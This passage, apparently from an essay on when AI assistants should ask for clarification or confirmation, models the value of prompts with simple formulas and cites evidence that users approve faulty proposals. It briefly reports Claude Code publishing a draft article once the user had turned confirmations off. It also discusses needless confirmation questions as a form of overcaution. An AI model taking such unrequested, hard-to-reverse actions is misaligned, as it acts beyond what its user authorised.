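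The objection therefore holds against a single strict threshold, but it does not justify letting models guess requests from silence. A record button or a longer wait gives a slow speaker more time. A device with a screen can also show a small notice instead of staying silent. If glancing at "Heard a sound, no request" carries a penalty of 0.02 and repeating a real request carries a penalty of 0.1, the notice is worth 0.9p − 0.02. At p = 0.05, where silence beat a spoken question, the notice is worth 0.025, slightly better than silence. It also tells people that they need to try again if the device ignored a real request.

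OpenAI's rule against asking for the same clarification twice is also useful here. If the assistant didn't understand someone the first time, repeating the sentence probably won't help, but spelling a word, typing it or choosing between two options may.

### Confirmations that nobody reads

Confirmation protects the user only if the user notices when the proposal is wrong. Let a be the share of wrong proposals that people approve anyway. Asking for confirmation is then worth:

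p − c − (1 − p)aL

For the folder, with p = 0.6, L = 10 and c = 0.3, this equals 0.3 − 4a. If people catch every mistake, confirmation is worth 0.3, as before. If they approve more than 7.5% of the wrong proposals, confirmation is worse than doing nothing. If they approve all of them, it is worse than acting without asking, because it does the same damage and also takes their time.

Some evidence suggests that a is often above 7.5%. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, people accepted at least 39% of faulty recommendations unchanged, whether or not the assistant had asked them questions first. Those faults were subtle, and a request to build an unwanted website would be easier to spot. But the study did not measure how people respond after many prompts in a day, when they are probably paying less attention, particularly if nearly all the prompts are correct. Users can also switch the prompts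 off, as Dwyer had done before Claude Code published the draft article.

OpenAI's guide warns against telling a model to "Always ask for confirmation before doing anything", since that leads to pointless questions before harmless lookups. Needless prompts may also make users more likely to approve important ones by mistake. Developers can keep confirmations rare by making more actions reversible. When a prompt is necessary, it should state what is unusual. "Delete machines 5, 6 and 7? You named 1, 2 and 3" is much harder to approve by mistake than "Proceed?"

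An open question such as "Which machines should I delete?" is even safer when the user is typing, because they cannot answer it with a reflexive yes. It takes longer to answer, though, and gives less protection in a noisy room, where a device can mistake background conversation for the answer, as the Echo in Portland did.
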